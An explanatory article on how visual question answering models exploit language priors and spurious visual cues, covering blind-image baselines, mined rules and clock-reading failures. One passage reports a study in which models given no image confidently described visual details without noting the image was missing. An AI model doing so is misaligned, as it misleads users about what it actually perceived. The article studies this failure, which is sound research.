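# Spurious correlations in visual question answering: how models guess times, seasons and places

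## How visual question answering works, and how a model can score without using the image

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. A system receives a photograph and a question such as "What is the man holding?" and returns an answer, usually a word or two, which researchers compare with people's answers. One use is helping people with impaired sight find out what is in front of them. Researchers have also treated VQA as a test of whether a machine understands a picture.

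Many questions about images have a usual answer. Grass is usually green, and most photographs with a bright sky were taken in the daytime. A model that has learned such regularities can answer correctly without doing what the question asks, and its score will be the same as if it had. A spurious correlation is a link like these that holds in most of the data but does not make the answer true. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on such a link instead of reading or reasoning. Shortcuts are easy to take on questions about times, seasons and places, because few photographs state their date or location, but nearly all contain something that tends to appear at a particular time or place.

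*Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models* (Manjunatha, Saini and Davis, 2018) begins with three questions that look similar but require different skills. To answer "What time is it?" about a photograph with a clock in it, a model has to find the hands, tell the long one from the short one, and convert their angles into a time. To answer "What is the title of the top book?", it has to read printed words. It can usually answer "What color is the grass?" without looking at the image. A benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) usually reports one average score across all three kinds of question.

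### The datasets and the score

Much of the early evidence comes from one dataset in two versions. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first, VQA v1. It used 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes from Microsoft's COCO collection, and paid crowd workers wrote three questions about each, 614,163 in all. The workers were asked to write questions that would stump an imaginary "smart robot", that any person looking at the scene would find easy, and that required the image to answer. Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase. About 38% of the questions had a "yes" or "no" answer, and 89% of all answers were a single word.

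*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) introduced the second version of the dataset, VQA v2. The VQA website gives April 2017 as the date of its full release. VQA v2 has about 1.1 million question-image pairs, nearly twice as many as the first version, and most of the added pairs combine an existing question with a new image.

People disagree about pictures, so the score allows for more than one right answer:

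accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

An answer that matches three of the ten people's answers earns full or nearly full marks. VQA's official scoring page, *Results Format Overview*, says that the program averages the score over all ten ways of leaving one person out, which keeps machine scores comparable with human ones. For example, if three people write "fall" and seven write "winter" for the season in a photograph of a park, a model that answers "fall" scores 1 in the seven subsets that leave out a "winter" answer and 2/3 in the three that leave out a "fall" answer. The average is (7 × 1 + 3 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.9, or 90%. "Winter" would have earned 100%, so two answers that cannot both be true can both score well.

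By contrast, the formula is harsh on answers about clock times. The scoring program converts answers to lower case, removes articles and turns number words into digits, then looks for an exact match. If everyone wrote "11:35", a model that answers "11:30" scores zero, the same as if it had given an unrelated answer.

### From a list of answers to free text

The systems of those years were classifiers. One neural network turned the image into a list of numbers, a second did the same for the question, and a final layer combined the two and assigned a probability to every answer on a fixed list. Agrawal and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent answers, which covered 82.67% of all answers in the data. Manjunatha and colleagues studied a later model with 3,000 possible answers and reported that such a list covers over 90%.

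This design limits which of the three questions above the model can answer. A book title that occurs once in the dataset will not be on the list, so the model cannot give it, however well it reads. The model can give a clock time only if enough other clocks in the training pictures showed the same time. It can always answer "green" for the grass.

Scores still rose quickly. In their survey *Visual Question Answering*, De Faria, Bastos and colleagues (2023) report that the best results went from 57.75% on the first dataset to 84.03% on the second. They also describe experiments in which well-known models failed to generalize to datasets with different sets of answers. The experimenters therefore recommended systems that generate their answers.

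Today's vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model already trained on a very large body of text. They write answers word by word instead of choosing from a fixed list, so they can give any time or title. But the language model has habits from its earlier training, and the incentive to give the usual answer remains. In *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue that the combined system relies on text and underuses the image because text is a denser and easier signal and language models are the more mature component.

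### Why training rewards the usual answer

That incentive comes from the way the models learn. Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss over all the training questions. The loss on each question is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. A model that ignores the image gets the lowest average loss by giving each answer a probability equal to how often it follows that question in the training data, or P(answer | question). The answer that the wording alone makes most likely is the language prior. If the model can also detect one cue in the image, such as a bright sky, its best prediction becomes P(answer | question, cue), and its lowest possible average loss either falls or stays the same.

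In an invented example, 100 training pictures come with the question "What time of day is it?", and the answer is "afternoon" for 50, "night" for 30 and "morning" for 20. A model that always answers "afternoon" is right 50 times, and the lowest loss possible without the image is about 1.03. Now suppose the sky is dark in the 30 night pictures and bright in the other 70. A model that detects only brightness, and answers "night" or "afternoon" accordingly, is right 80 times, and the lowest possible loss falls by about three-fifths, to 0.42. To get the 20 mornings right, the model would have to use the direction of shadows, a breakfast table or a clock, each of which helps in only a few pictures and is harder to detect than brightness. It can eventually learn to use these cues if the data contain enough cases that need them, but training puts little pressure on it to learn them first.

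This procedure uses only frequencies, so it can't distinguish a good reason from a coincidence. The distinction matters because using a cue is often right. Snow on the ground is real evidence of winter because cold weather produces it, and a person asked to name the season on a snowy street would use it too. But the same white patch on a glacier in July is evidence of altitude.

Whether a cue counts as evidence depends on where the picture comes from and on the exact question. In most of the world, a bright sky rules out night, but it doesn't distinguish morning from afternoon. Bare branches make summer unlikely, but they don't establish that it is fall, because they stay bare until spring. If the picture also contains a legible clock and the question is "What time is it?", even a sound inference from the light is a shortcut, because the question is about the time shown on the clock. If one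 model reads the clock and another infers the same correct answer from the sky, the accuracy formula gives both the same score.

### What a model scores blind

The simplest way to measure how high a score is possible from the question alone is to withhold the image. Agrawal and colleagues tested both models and people this way in the paper that introduced the dataset.

| Who or what answers | What they have to go on | Accuracy on VQA v1 |
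|---|---|---|
| Constant answer "yes" | nothing | 29.66% |
| Most common answer for the question type | the question's opening words | 37.54% |
| People | the question | 40.81% |
| Neural model | the question | 50.39% |
| Same model with image features | question and image | 57.75% |
| People | question and image | 83.30% |

The first row is a constant-answer baseline, the score for giving the same answer to every question. Any score in this field needs such a baseline for comparison. The human and machine rows come from different portions of the test data, so small differences between them mean little. Seeing the image raised the model's accuracy by about 7 points and people's by more than 40. For questions that begin "Is the", image features did not help the model. A question-only model scored 70.76% and its counterpart with the image scored 69.87%, while people who could see the image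 scored 95.67%.

Without seeing the images, the model scored almost ten points higher than people did. Both could draw on some form of common sense, but the model had also learned patterns from hundreds of thousands of answers to the same dataset's questions. Goyal and colleagues list some of these patterns. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "yes" was right for 98% of those that began "Is there a clock". The second figure is so high because workers looked at the picture while they wrote the questions, and people seldom ask about a clock tower that is not there. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" would have scored 87% on them.

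Multiple-choice questions can make it even easier to score without using the image, because the options themselves can contain clues. In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) trained a small network on Visual7W, a dataset with four options per question, using only the options, without the image or question. It chose correctly 52.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On "When" questions, many of them about the time of day, it scored 74.3%. Adding the question and image raised that to 82.1%. Most of the apparent skill at telling day from night could therefore be obtained from the options alone, presumably because most of the photographs show daytime and the people writing wrong options had to choose something else. When the researchers trained the full model on VQA data and tested it on Visual7W without further training, it scored 41.7%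 on "When" questions. A model that could judge the time of day from pictures should have scored higher, although answers are also phrased differently in the two datasets.

Manjunatha and colleagues report that a model with no access to the image answered about 48% of questions correctly on v1 of the VQA dataset and about 43% on v2. They judged 88% of its answers to 200 random v2 questions to be at least plausible. Asked what kind of bird was perched on a branch, the model answered "owl", but the bird was a sparrow. Asked what a girl had on her face, it answered "sunglasses", but she had nothing on her face. It correctly answered "mozzarella" for the cheese on a pizza. One of the few implausible answers was "electric", for the brand of a stove. The exact 88% figure should not carry much weight, because the researchers made the judgements themselves on a small sample, and "yes" is a plausible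 reply to almost any yes/no question. The examples are better evidence that the model had learned which kind of answer fits which wording, such as naming a bird when asked about a bird. This is why even its wrong answers can sound as if they were based on the image.

### What the paired images of VQA v2 changed

Goyal and colleagues designed the second dataset to produce the fall from 48% to 43%. They saw that they had to spread out P(answer | question), the distribution of answers to each question, because "yes" and "no" could be equally common across the whole dataset while "Is there a clock" still predicted "yes". For a photograph with its question and answer, a computer found the 24 most similar photographs in the collection, and a worker chose one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten new workers then answered the question for the new photograph. A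 model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both photographs in a pair, so it must get at least one wrong.

Models trained on the old data did worse on the new data. The accuracy of the 2016 VQA challenge winner fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. One well-regarded model gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%. Training on the new data lowered the share of pairs with identical answers to 49.4% and raised the share with both answers right to 17.7%.

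The language prior remained, partly for practical reasons and partly because of the design. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable partner among the 24 candidates. For example, it is hard to find a photograph where the answer to "What color is the banana?" isn't "yellow". In about 9% of cases, the ten new answerers settled on the same answer as before, so the two images did not form a valid pair. The new answers were also unevenly distributed. "Baseball" overtook "tennis" as the most common sport, and a model that always answered "yes" still scored 61.20% on v2's yes/no questions. Even when a pair is perfect, a blind model gives the same answer for both images and can get one of them right, so it can still score up to half the marks. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016), which used an earlier paired dataset of clip-art scenes, gave credit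 only when a model answered both members of a pair correctly, a rule under which a blind model scores zero.

Pairing has another limit, which matters more for times and seasons. It changes how well the question alone predicts the answer, P(answer | question), but largely doesn't change how well the question and a visual cue together predict it, P(answer | question, cue). If "What time of day is it?" is paired with both a sunlit street and a dark one, the model has to use the image, but it can still answer from the sky alone. A shortcut that combines words in the question with something visible is called a multimodal shortcut, and a model can learn one as readily from a balanced dataset as from an unbalanced one.

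### Current models with the image removed

Researchers repeated the blind test many times in 2025 and 2026 on much more capable models, and the results depend heavily on the benchmark.

Many questions in VQA v2 can still be answered without the image. *DatBench* (2026), by the DatologyAI team, ran 27 vision-language models of modest size with the images removed and found that over 70% of the v2 samples "can be answered correctly using language priors alone". That figure is a share of questions, based on pooled results from many models, rather than any one model's score. It does not mean that blind accuracy has risen from 43% to 70%, since a larger pool of models will answer more questions correctly by luck.

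Models can also score above chance on exam-style benchmarks without using the image. Zheng and colleagues gave the open model Qwen2.5-VL questions from MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice problems from many academic subjects, and replaced each picture with a plain white one. When the larger version of the model answered directly, its score fell from 57.80% to 40.17% with four options and from 43.94% to 28.32% with ten. Black images or random noise gave the same scores to within about a tenth of a point. Chance is 25% with four options and 10% with ten, so the model kept roughly half of what it had scored above chance.

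In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested stronger systems (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) on six general and medical benchmarks. They divided each model's accuracy without images (or video, for two of the six) by its accuracy with them. On average the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and was highest on the medical ones. This ratio overstates how well the models do without images, because it includes lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that scores 80% with the picture would keep 31% of that by choosing at random. Still, chance explains well under half of the accuracy the models kept.

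In the same experiments, the models mostly did not point out that the image was missing. On a separate set of questions about missing images, every model family tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it was less accurate than when it answered as though the image were there. A blind test that asks for a guess may therefore understate how much a model can get from the text.

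*MMGist* (2026) had five models answer benchmark questions from the text alone, eight times each, and identifies two reasons they can score without the image. Sometimes the wording or the options leave only one sensible answer, and sometimes the question asks for a fact the model learned in training. Text-only accuracy reached 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) separates general knowledge from patterns specific to a benchmark. It trains a model on part of a test set's text, without images, and tests it on the rest, so any gain must come from patterns in the questions and answers. The gains were 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, which both generate their questions from templates. On MMMU, the parent of MMMU-Pro, this training helped little, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice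 questions correctly without the image, which looks more like the result of general knowledge.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays, and tested it on held-out questions. It outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its advantage came from having trained on the benchmark, as it did for the 2015 model that outscored people when neither could see the images.

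The questions in other benchmarks reveal very little about the answers. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), where the questions were generated from the images, open models scored 34 to 61 points lower without the image, even on the easiest phrasing. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) used 300 yes/no questions, and most models scored 50% without the image. Several of them answered "no" to everything, which was correct half the time. On the same questions, the model LLaVA scored 94% with the intact image and 78% under the heavier of two blackout settings, so part of the image was often enough to answer correctly.

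In the most recent control, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, on 522 visual tasks with the pictures and videos removed and all else unchanged. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts and only 4 on all three. Many of the passes were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower had gone in front of a boat or behind it, and the model was right once and changed its answer on the next two tries. The wording of one task gave away the answer. It asked what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and the model described a flash flood with uprooted trees. Carefully written questions can evidently make a benchmark resistant to blind answering, even by a model this strong.

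A high blind score shows that a model *could* have answered without the picture, but not that it ignored the picture when it had one. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) tests for this by recording each model's blind answer, then showing it the image and asking again. Its Prior Adherence Rate is the share of wrong blind answers that the model repeats even though the image shows the correct one. A second measure, Filtered Accuracy, excludes every question the model got right blind.

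Both measures show whether a model relies on the wording of the question, but they can't show whether it uses the wrong part of the image. A blind test removes the whole image, so a model that answers "afternoon" because the sky is bright scores worse, just as a model that reads the clock does.

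## Mining a model's answers for the rules it follows

Manjunatha and colleagues ran one VQA model on more than 200,000 questions to find out which parts of a picture the model depends on. For each question, they recorded its words, the region of the picture that the model weighted most heavily, and the model's answer. They then searched these records for recurring combinations and produced a list of rules that a person can read. One rule links the word "where" and an aircraft in the picture to the answer "airport".

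The search technique, association rule mining, is much older than VQA. Retailers use it on till receipts to find products that customers tend to buy together. Here each question corresponds to a receipt, and its words, the image region and the answer to the products on it.

### From a picture to a row in a database

The researchers used a simple model that Vahid Kazemi and Ali Elqursh published in 2017. Its accuracy was within 4% of the best system at the time, excluding systems that used extra data or combined several models. For each question, the model computes attention maps, which are 14 by 14 grids of weights that determine how much each region of the picture contributes to the answer. The researchers used the second map.

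From each map they cut out the smallest rectangle that held at least 30% of the total weight. If G(p) is the weight of cell p, the box has to satisfy:

sum of G(p) over the cells in the box ≥ 0.3 × sum of G(p) over all cells

A 14-by-14 grid has 15 lines in each direction, and any two vertical and two horizontal lines enclose a box. That makes 105 × 105 = 11,025 possible boxes, few enough for a computer to try them all. The box must hold at least 30% of the weight, so it can be a single cell if that cell holds 30%, but it has to cover 60 of the 196 cells if the weight is spread evenly. The researchers set this threshold low because a bigger box would include objects that had little to do with the answer.

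No two crops from photographs are identical, so a program can't count how often one recurs. The researchers therefore grouped similar image patches into "visual words." They took 300,000 patches from COCO's training photographs, used an image-recognition network to turn each patch into a list of numbers, and sorted the lists into 1,250 clusters, each of which is a visual word. Some visual words correspond to single objects, such as zebras or pizza, and others to whole situations, such as people eating or a cat on a toilet. They then labeled each crop with the visual word it most resembled.

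Every question then becomes one row in a database. One of the paper's examples is "Which dessert are you tempted to try?", asked about a picture in which the attention falls on some donuts. The row contains the seven question words, the visual word for donuts and the answer "donut". The database treats the answer "donut" as a different item from the word "donut" in a question.

A program next finds every set of items that occurs together often enough. There are more than 40,000 different items, so it can't check every possible set. But no set can be more common than any of its parts, so once a pair of items is too rare, the program can skip every larger set that contains the pair. The Apriori algorithm, which Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant published in 1994, then turns the frequent sets into rules of the form A → C, where A is the cue and C is what goes with it. The researchers kept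 only the rules that run from the question and image to the answer. They assumed that the cue leads to the answer, but this step doesn't test that.

### Support, confidence and the number of cases

Two numbers describe each rule. Let N be the number of rows, n(A) the number that contain the cue, and n(A and C) the number that contain both the cue and the answer. Then:

support = n(A and C) / N

confidence = n(A and C) / n(A)

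Support measures how common the combination is, and confidence measures how often the model gives the answer when the cue is present. Confidence estimates P(answer | question, cue), using the model's answers rather than the correct ones. The researchers generally kept rules with a confidence above 0.2.

The reported support values are hard to interpret because they are so small. For example, the rule linking "where" in the question and an aircraft in the image to the answer "airport" has a support of 21.9263 × 10⁻⁵ and a confidence of 0.61. Multiplying the support by the 214,354 questions in the VQA v2 validation set shows that the model gave this answer with this cue 47 times. Dividing 47 by 0.61 gives about 77 cases with the cue, so the model gave some other answer in the remaining 30 or so. The same arithmetic works for every rule with published figures.

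| Cue | Answer | Support (× 10⁻⁵) | Confidence | Cases with cue and answer | Cases with cue (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "where", aircraft | airport | 21.9263 | 0.61 | 47 | 77 |
| "why", "blurry" | movement | 6.06473 | 0.46 | 13 | 28 |
| "why", "helmet" | safety | 4.66518 | 0.77 | 10 | 13 |
| "what", "woman", "doing", a visual word | texting | 1.86607 | 0.40 | 4 | 10 |

The last row is the weakest rule on the published list. It rests on only ten cases, so its confidence is a rough estimate. If those cases were a random sample of such questions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 17% to 69%, compared with 50% to 71% for the airport rule. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the program searched a huge number of combinations, and some small coincidences will pass the thresholds in any search of that size.

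Manjunatha and colleagues give support and confidence for 30 rules, half of which rest on 11 cases or fewer. All 30 together account for at most 428 of the model's answers, only 0.2% of the total. The researchers chose the rules as instructive examples, so 0.2% is not an estimate of how much of the model's behavior follows rules.

The paper opens with four rules about times and seasons, including bright sky to "afternoon" and leafless trees to "fall". Neither the 2018 preprint nor the version that appeared in 2019 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, gives their support or confidence. The caption says only that each rule represents several questions. If the usual threshold applied, the model gave the listed answer in more than a fifth of the cases with the cue. That share could be 25% or 95%, so readers can't tell whether the model answered "fall" for leafless trees only sometimes or almost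 always.

### What a mined rule leaves open

A mined rule does not show that the model's answer was wrong. The database contains the model's answers but not the correct ones, so the confidence of 0.61 for "airport" does not measure accuracy. Most parked airliners are at airports, so the model may have been right in nearly all of the 47 cases. Manjunatha and colleagues call their rules biases, but some could equally describe a model that had learned where aircraft are found.

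Even a high confidence shows that a cue matters only if the model gives the same answer less often when the cue is missing. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 70% of questions that begin "Is there", whether or not the image shows a dog. A rule from "is there" and a dog to "yes" would have a confidence of 0.7, even though the dog makes no difference. The published tables do not include how often the model gives each answer without the cue. That frequency is presumably close to zero for a rare answer such as "airport", but it could be large for "afternoon", which may be the model's usual answer to a question about the time of day.

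A rule also doesn't show that the attended patch caused the answer. The box may hold as little as 30% of the model's attention, and the researchers assumed that the model attends to just one part of each image. Pictures of parked aircraft tend to contain a runway or a terminal as well. If the model responded to the runway while the box contained a wing, the mined rule would be the same as if it had responded to the wing. Testing whether the aircraft caused the answer would require changing it and leaving the rest of the picture alone.

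The vocabulary also limits the method. Manjunatha and colleagues point out that their image-recognition network is trained to be somewhat insensitive to color, so rules that depend on color are hard to find. This is a serious gap for questions about seasons, because leaf color may be what distinguishes a summer tree from an autumn one. Some visual words are also wrong or too broad. One cluster mixes toothbrushes with scissors, so any rule that uses it fails to distinguish between the two.

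Several of the "why" rules contain no visual word. For example, one links "why" and "blurry" to the answer "movement". The researchers take this as a strong sign that the model has memorized the answers. They suggest that it would answer "movement" even for an unrelated picture, but do not report testing this. The rule could also lack a visual word because blurry photographs show all kinds of things. The attended patches may be scattered over many visual words, none of which occurs often enough to enter a rule. The rule's confidence of 0.46 also means that the model gave a different answer in more than half of the cases with these two words, so something else in the question or picture must have affected the answer.

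### Mining the training data instead

In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) criticized the earlier rules for depending on a single model's attention maps and predictions, and for serving mainly as illustrations. They applied much the same mining procedure to the questions and correct answers in the VQA v2 training set, without using any model's answers. To describe the images, they ran an object detector, a network that finds and labels objects, and added every label to the database.

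| | Manjunatha and colleagues | Dancette and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 214,354 validation questions | about 413,000 training questions |
| Answer in each row | the model's prediction | the correct answer |
| Visual items | one of 1,250 visual words, for the attended patch | all detected objects, from 1,600 labels |
| "Support" | share of all rows with cue and answer | number of rows with the cue |
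| "Confidence" | how often the model gives the answer | how often the answer is correct |
| Minimum confidence | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The two groups define support and confidence differently. Under the second group's definitions, the airport rule would have a support of 77, not 47, and its confidence would depend on how many of those 77 pictures people had identified as taken at an airport.

Dancette and colleagues also filter out some irrelevant cues. They delete a longer rule if it gives the same answer as a shorter one but with lower confidence. In their example, "is there" predicts "yes" with 70% confidence, and adding "cat" lowers this to 60%, so they delete the longer rule. When two rules have the same cue but different answers, they keep only the one with higher confidence.

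About 1.12 million rules remained, some 90% of them multimodal, meaning that they combine question words with objects. Many rules overlap, so there are fewer separate regularities than the total suggests. For example, one rule contains "what", "animals" and a giraffe, and another contains the same items plus "these". For about 92% of the questions that multimodal rules matched, the most confident applicable rule was multimodal.

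The researchers then checked whether the rules held on new questions. The words "what" and "sport", together with a racket in the image, predicted "tennis" correctly for 98% of 667 training questions and 99% of 291 validation questions. Another rule used only words, predicting "white" from "what color is" and "snow", and was right for 96% of 92 validation questions. It failed, for example, on a question about the color of a snow suit, which was pink. The rules ignore word order, so they cannot distinguish a question about snow from one about a snow suit. A simple voting system that combined 115,718 of the rules scored 42.26% on the validation set, close to the 44.12% of a neural network that was given only the questions.

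A rule mined from the training data identifies a shortcut available to any model trained on that data, but it can't show that a particular model uses it. Because the researchers know the correct answers, however, they can find questions where a rule fails and check how a model answers them. They compared the rules with the predictions of two VQA models, UpDown and ViLBERT. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It matched 31 validation questions and was right for 27 of them. Both models answered "skateboarding" to all 31, including the four for which it was wrong. A model that wasn't given the image never gave that answer, so the two models must have been using the images.

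This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the earlier rules provide, but it has weaknesses. The researchers selected the rules with the highest agreement from more than a million candidates, and some of those they list match only three to ten validation questions, so a few perfect matches could arise by chance. Some of the apparent failures come from the detector, which in one case labeled a scooter as a skateboard. A model that agrees with a rule may also be responding to something else in the same pictures, such as a ramp.

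More recent work still examines the data rather than the model. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* uses a language model and also a random forest, a collection of small decision trees, which shows which features of a question predict its answer. For VSI-Bench's questions about the size of an object, the average size of that kind of object provided nearly all the predictive power. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books were the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that offered them. A model can learn patterns like these without seeing the test. When the researchers trained a video model on 10,000 other questions from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. They acknowledge that their audit can't detect cues that involve the image.

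### Automated discovery on vision-language models

Attention maps are no help with a commercial model whose inner workings are closed to outsiders. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, introduced a method that needs only a model's answers. For a target object such as a fire hydrant, they had GPT-4 list up to 32 things that often appear near it, such as a road. An object detector then ranked a collection of photographs by how clearly each of these things was visible. The researchers took the 50 or 100 pictures at each end of the ranking and asked the model under test, in three different wordings, whether the object was there. When all the pictures contain the object, the measure is:

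gap = P("yes" | object, cue) − P("yes" | object, no cue)

Each term is a confidence as defined above, so the gap provides the comparison missing from the tables of Manjunatha and colleagues. A second version uses only pictures without the object, where every "yes" is an error. Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, recognized 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. In pictures without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in other pictures.

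On COCO photographs, GPT-4o-mini's recognition rate fell from 88.0% with the strongest cue to 67.6% without it. For Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, it fell from 96.9% to 86.4%. When the object was missing, the cue raised Qwen3.5's rate of false "yes" answers from 0.3% to 6.8%. A newer model can evidently score high overall and still rely on the surroundings.

These gaps are probably somewhat too large. For each object the researchers keep the cue with the biggest gap, and the biggest of many noisy differences is above zero even if no cue has any effect. With 100 pictures on each side and a true recognition rate of 85%, chance alone gives the differences a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the largest of a dozen independent differences would average about 8. The researchers compared their results with a random baseline and concluded that the signals were statistically significant. In 93% of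 sampled cases on COCO, people agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present.

Hosseini and colleagues also warned the models about the strongest cue by naming it in the prompt. For Qwen2-VL, this roughly halved the rate of false "yes" answers on pictures with the cue, from 9.5% to 4.8%, but the recognition gap grew from 6.2 to 8.1 points. Simple classifiers trained on the output of an image encoder alone had gaps of similar size, so at least part of the association is already present before the language model processes the image.

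The method could be applied to seasons, for example by ranking street scenes by the amount of snow and asking whether it is winter, but Hosseini and colleagues tested only whether objects were present. They also removed proposed cues that a detector has trouble finding, such as sunlight. So two different methods, seven years apart, are both weak on light and color, which matter most for guessing the time of day.

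Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, do without a list of suspected cues. They study models that rank images by how well they fit a text query, rather than models that answer questions. A captioning model describes every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the things that the captions mention. For each thing *e*, the researchers compare two frequencies:

Δ(*e*) = share of top-ranked images with *e* − share of all images with *e*

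When one model ranked faces for the query "person", the share of smiling faces was 12.3 percentage points higher among the top results than in the whole collection. Smiling has no bearing on whether someone is a person, so the ranking reflects a learned association. The researchers could check 15 such results on a second collection of faces, and 14 went in the same direction.

The researchers work out how possible errors in the captions affect the measured difference. If the captioner mentions *e* in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that don't, the measured difference is (α − β) times the true one. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 14. The direction stays correct as long as α is greater than β. However, the derivation assumes that α and β are the same for the top-ranked images as for the rest. This may not hold if the captioner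 has the same bias as the model under study, for example because both associate snow with winter. Parent and colleagues note that the method finds associations by frequency, without assessing whether they are harmful or relevant in context, so people still have to judge that.

Another approach is to search for errors directly. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to train a questioner that adapts its questions to a particular model's weaknesses. As training goes on, the questions become more complex and focus more on details that do not stand out in the picture. This can find errors that a person would not have thought to look for. To identify the cues behind those errors, someone still has to work out what the failures have in common and whether the model would have answered correctly without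 it.

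## Clock times: the right format and the wrong time

Manjunatha and colleagues open their paper with four rules, one of which concerns clocks. If a question contained the words "what", "time", "clock" and "show", and the model attended to a clock face, it tended to answer "11:30". More generally, a clock face led the model to answer in hours and minutes. So the model had learned the right kind of answer for a clock, but nothing in the rule suggests that it had learned to read the hands.

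The paper does not explain why the answer was 11:30. The likely reason is that the model could recognize a clock but not read it, so it learned to give the most common time among its training clocks. If 11:30 was right for 5% of those clocks and no other time was right for more than 2%, the model would answer "11:30" for every clock, even though it assigned that answer only a 5% probability of being right.

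### How to read a dial

The minute hand goes around the dial in 60 minutes, so it moves 6 degrees a minute. The hour hand takes 12 hours, so it moves 30 degrees an hour, or half a degree a minute. If H is the hour, M is the minutes, and we measure angles clockwise from the 12, then:

minute-hand angle = 6 × M

hour-hand angle = 30 × H + M / 2

To read a clock, a person or a model first has to tell the hands apart, usually by their length. Dividing the minute hand's angle by 6 gives the minutes, and dividing the hour hand's angle by 30 and rounding down gives the hour.

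At 10:10, the minute hand is at 60 degrees and the hour hand at 305. The minutes are 60 / 6 = 10, and the hour is 305 / 30 = 10.17, which rounds down to 10. A reader who swaps the hands gets an hour of 60 / 30 = 2 and 305 / 6 = 50.8 minutes, or about 2:51, which is wrong by 4 hours and 41 minutes. The hands can't show that time, because at 2:51 the hour hand would be near the 3, at about 85 degrees, but the hand mistaken for it points at the 2. A careful reader could notice the mismatch and swap the hands back.

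This check does not always work. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that reads scanned forms from the Mini-Cog, a short dementia screening test in which people draw a clock. One drawing had arms of nearly equal length, which the researchers read as 12:20 and the model as 4:00. Swapping the hands of a clock at 12:20 gives 4:02 to the nearest minute, with the hour hand only one degree off, so nothing looks wrong. If the arms had pointed straight at the 12 and the 4, 4:00 would be the better reading, because at 12:20 the hour hand should be 10 degrees past the 12.

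A 6-degree error in reading the minute hand changes the answer by a minute, while the same error in reading the hour hand often changes nothing but can change the answer by an hour. At 10:10 the hour hand is only 5 degrees past the 10, so a reader who places it 6 degrees too early gets 9:10. The Mini-Cog system made this kind of mistake when it read 11:15 as 10:15.

### Scores close to chance

A 12-hour dial has 12 × 60 = 720 possible readings to the minute, so a random guess is exactly right about 0.14% of the time. The error, measured the shorter way around the dial, is at most six hours. Random guesses make every error in that range about equally likely, so the average error is 3 hours, or 10,800 seconds. For the minutes alone, the average error is 15 minutes.

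If the clocks show times spread evenly around the dial, a model that always answers 10:10 has an average error of 3 hours, the same as a model that guesses at random. An average error close to 3 hours therefore suggests that a model is not reading the clock, but it isn't enough to tell whether the model is guessing at random or repeating one time.

In *Lost in Time*, Saxena, Gema and Minervini (2025) tested seven models on 62 clocks of six kinds: standard clocks, black dials, Roman numerals, hands shaped like arrows, clocks without a second hand, and easy clocks set exactly on the hour. They asked each model what time the clock showed and told it to give only the time.

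| Model | Exactly right (of 62) | Share | Hour error | Minute error | Average total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 14 | 22.58% | 1.82 | 6.40 | 1 h 48 min |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 8.06% | 2.29 | 11.97 | 2 h 18 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 6.45% | 2.13 | 12.32 | 2 h 13 min |
| GPT-o1 | 3 | 4.84% | 2.21 | 8.19 | 2 h 13 min |
| Llama 3.2-Vision | 2 | 3.23% | 3.02 | 13.08 | 3 h 0 min |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 2 | 3.23% | 3.06 | 10.73 | 3 h 5 min |
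| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0 | 0% | 3.06 | 13.16 | 3 h 6 min |
| *Random guess* | *0.1* | *0.14%* | *3.00* | *15.00* | *3 h 0 min* |

The three open models at the bottom were no closer to the correct time than a random guess. The other four did better, so they must have been getting some information from the dial.

Saxena and colleagues list which models failed at each full hour, and by that list the twelve easy clocks account for 23 of the 30 exact answers in the table. The seven models gave 350 answers on the other 50 clocks, and 7 of those were right.

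Some of the correct answers may have been luck. Six of the seven models correctly read the clock at 12:00, but Llama and MiniCPM also answered "12:00" for a clock showing 7:00. MiniCPM's two exact answers were for 10:00 and 12:00, and in the paper's samples it also gave both times for other clocks.

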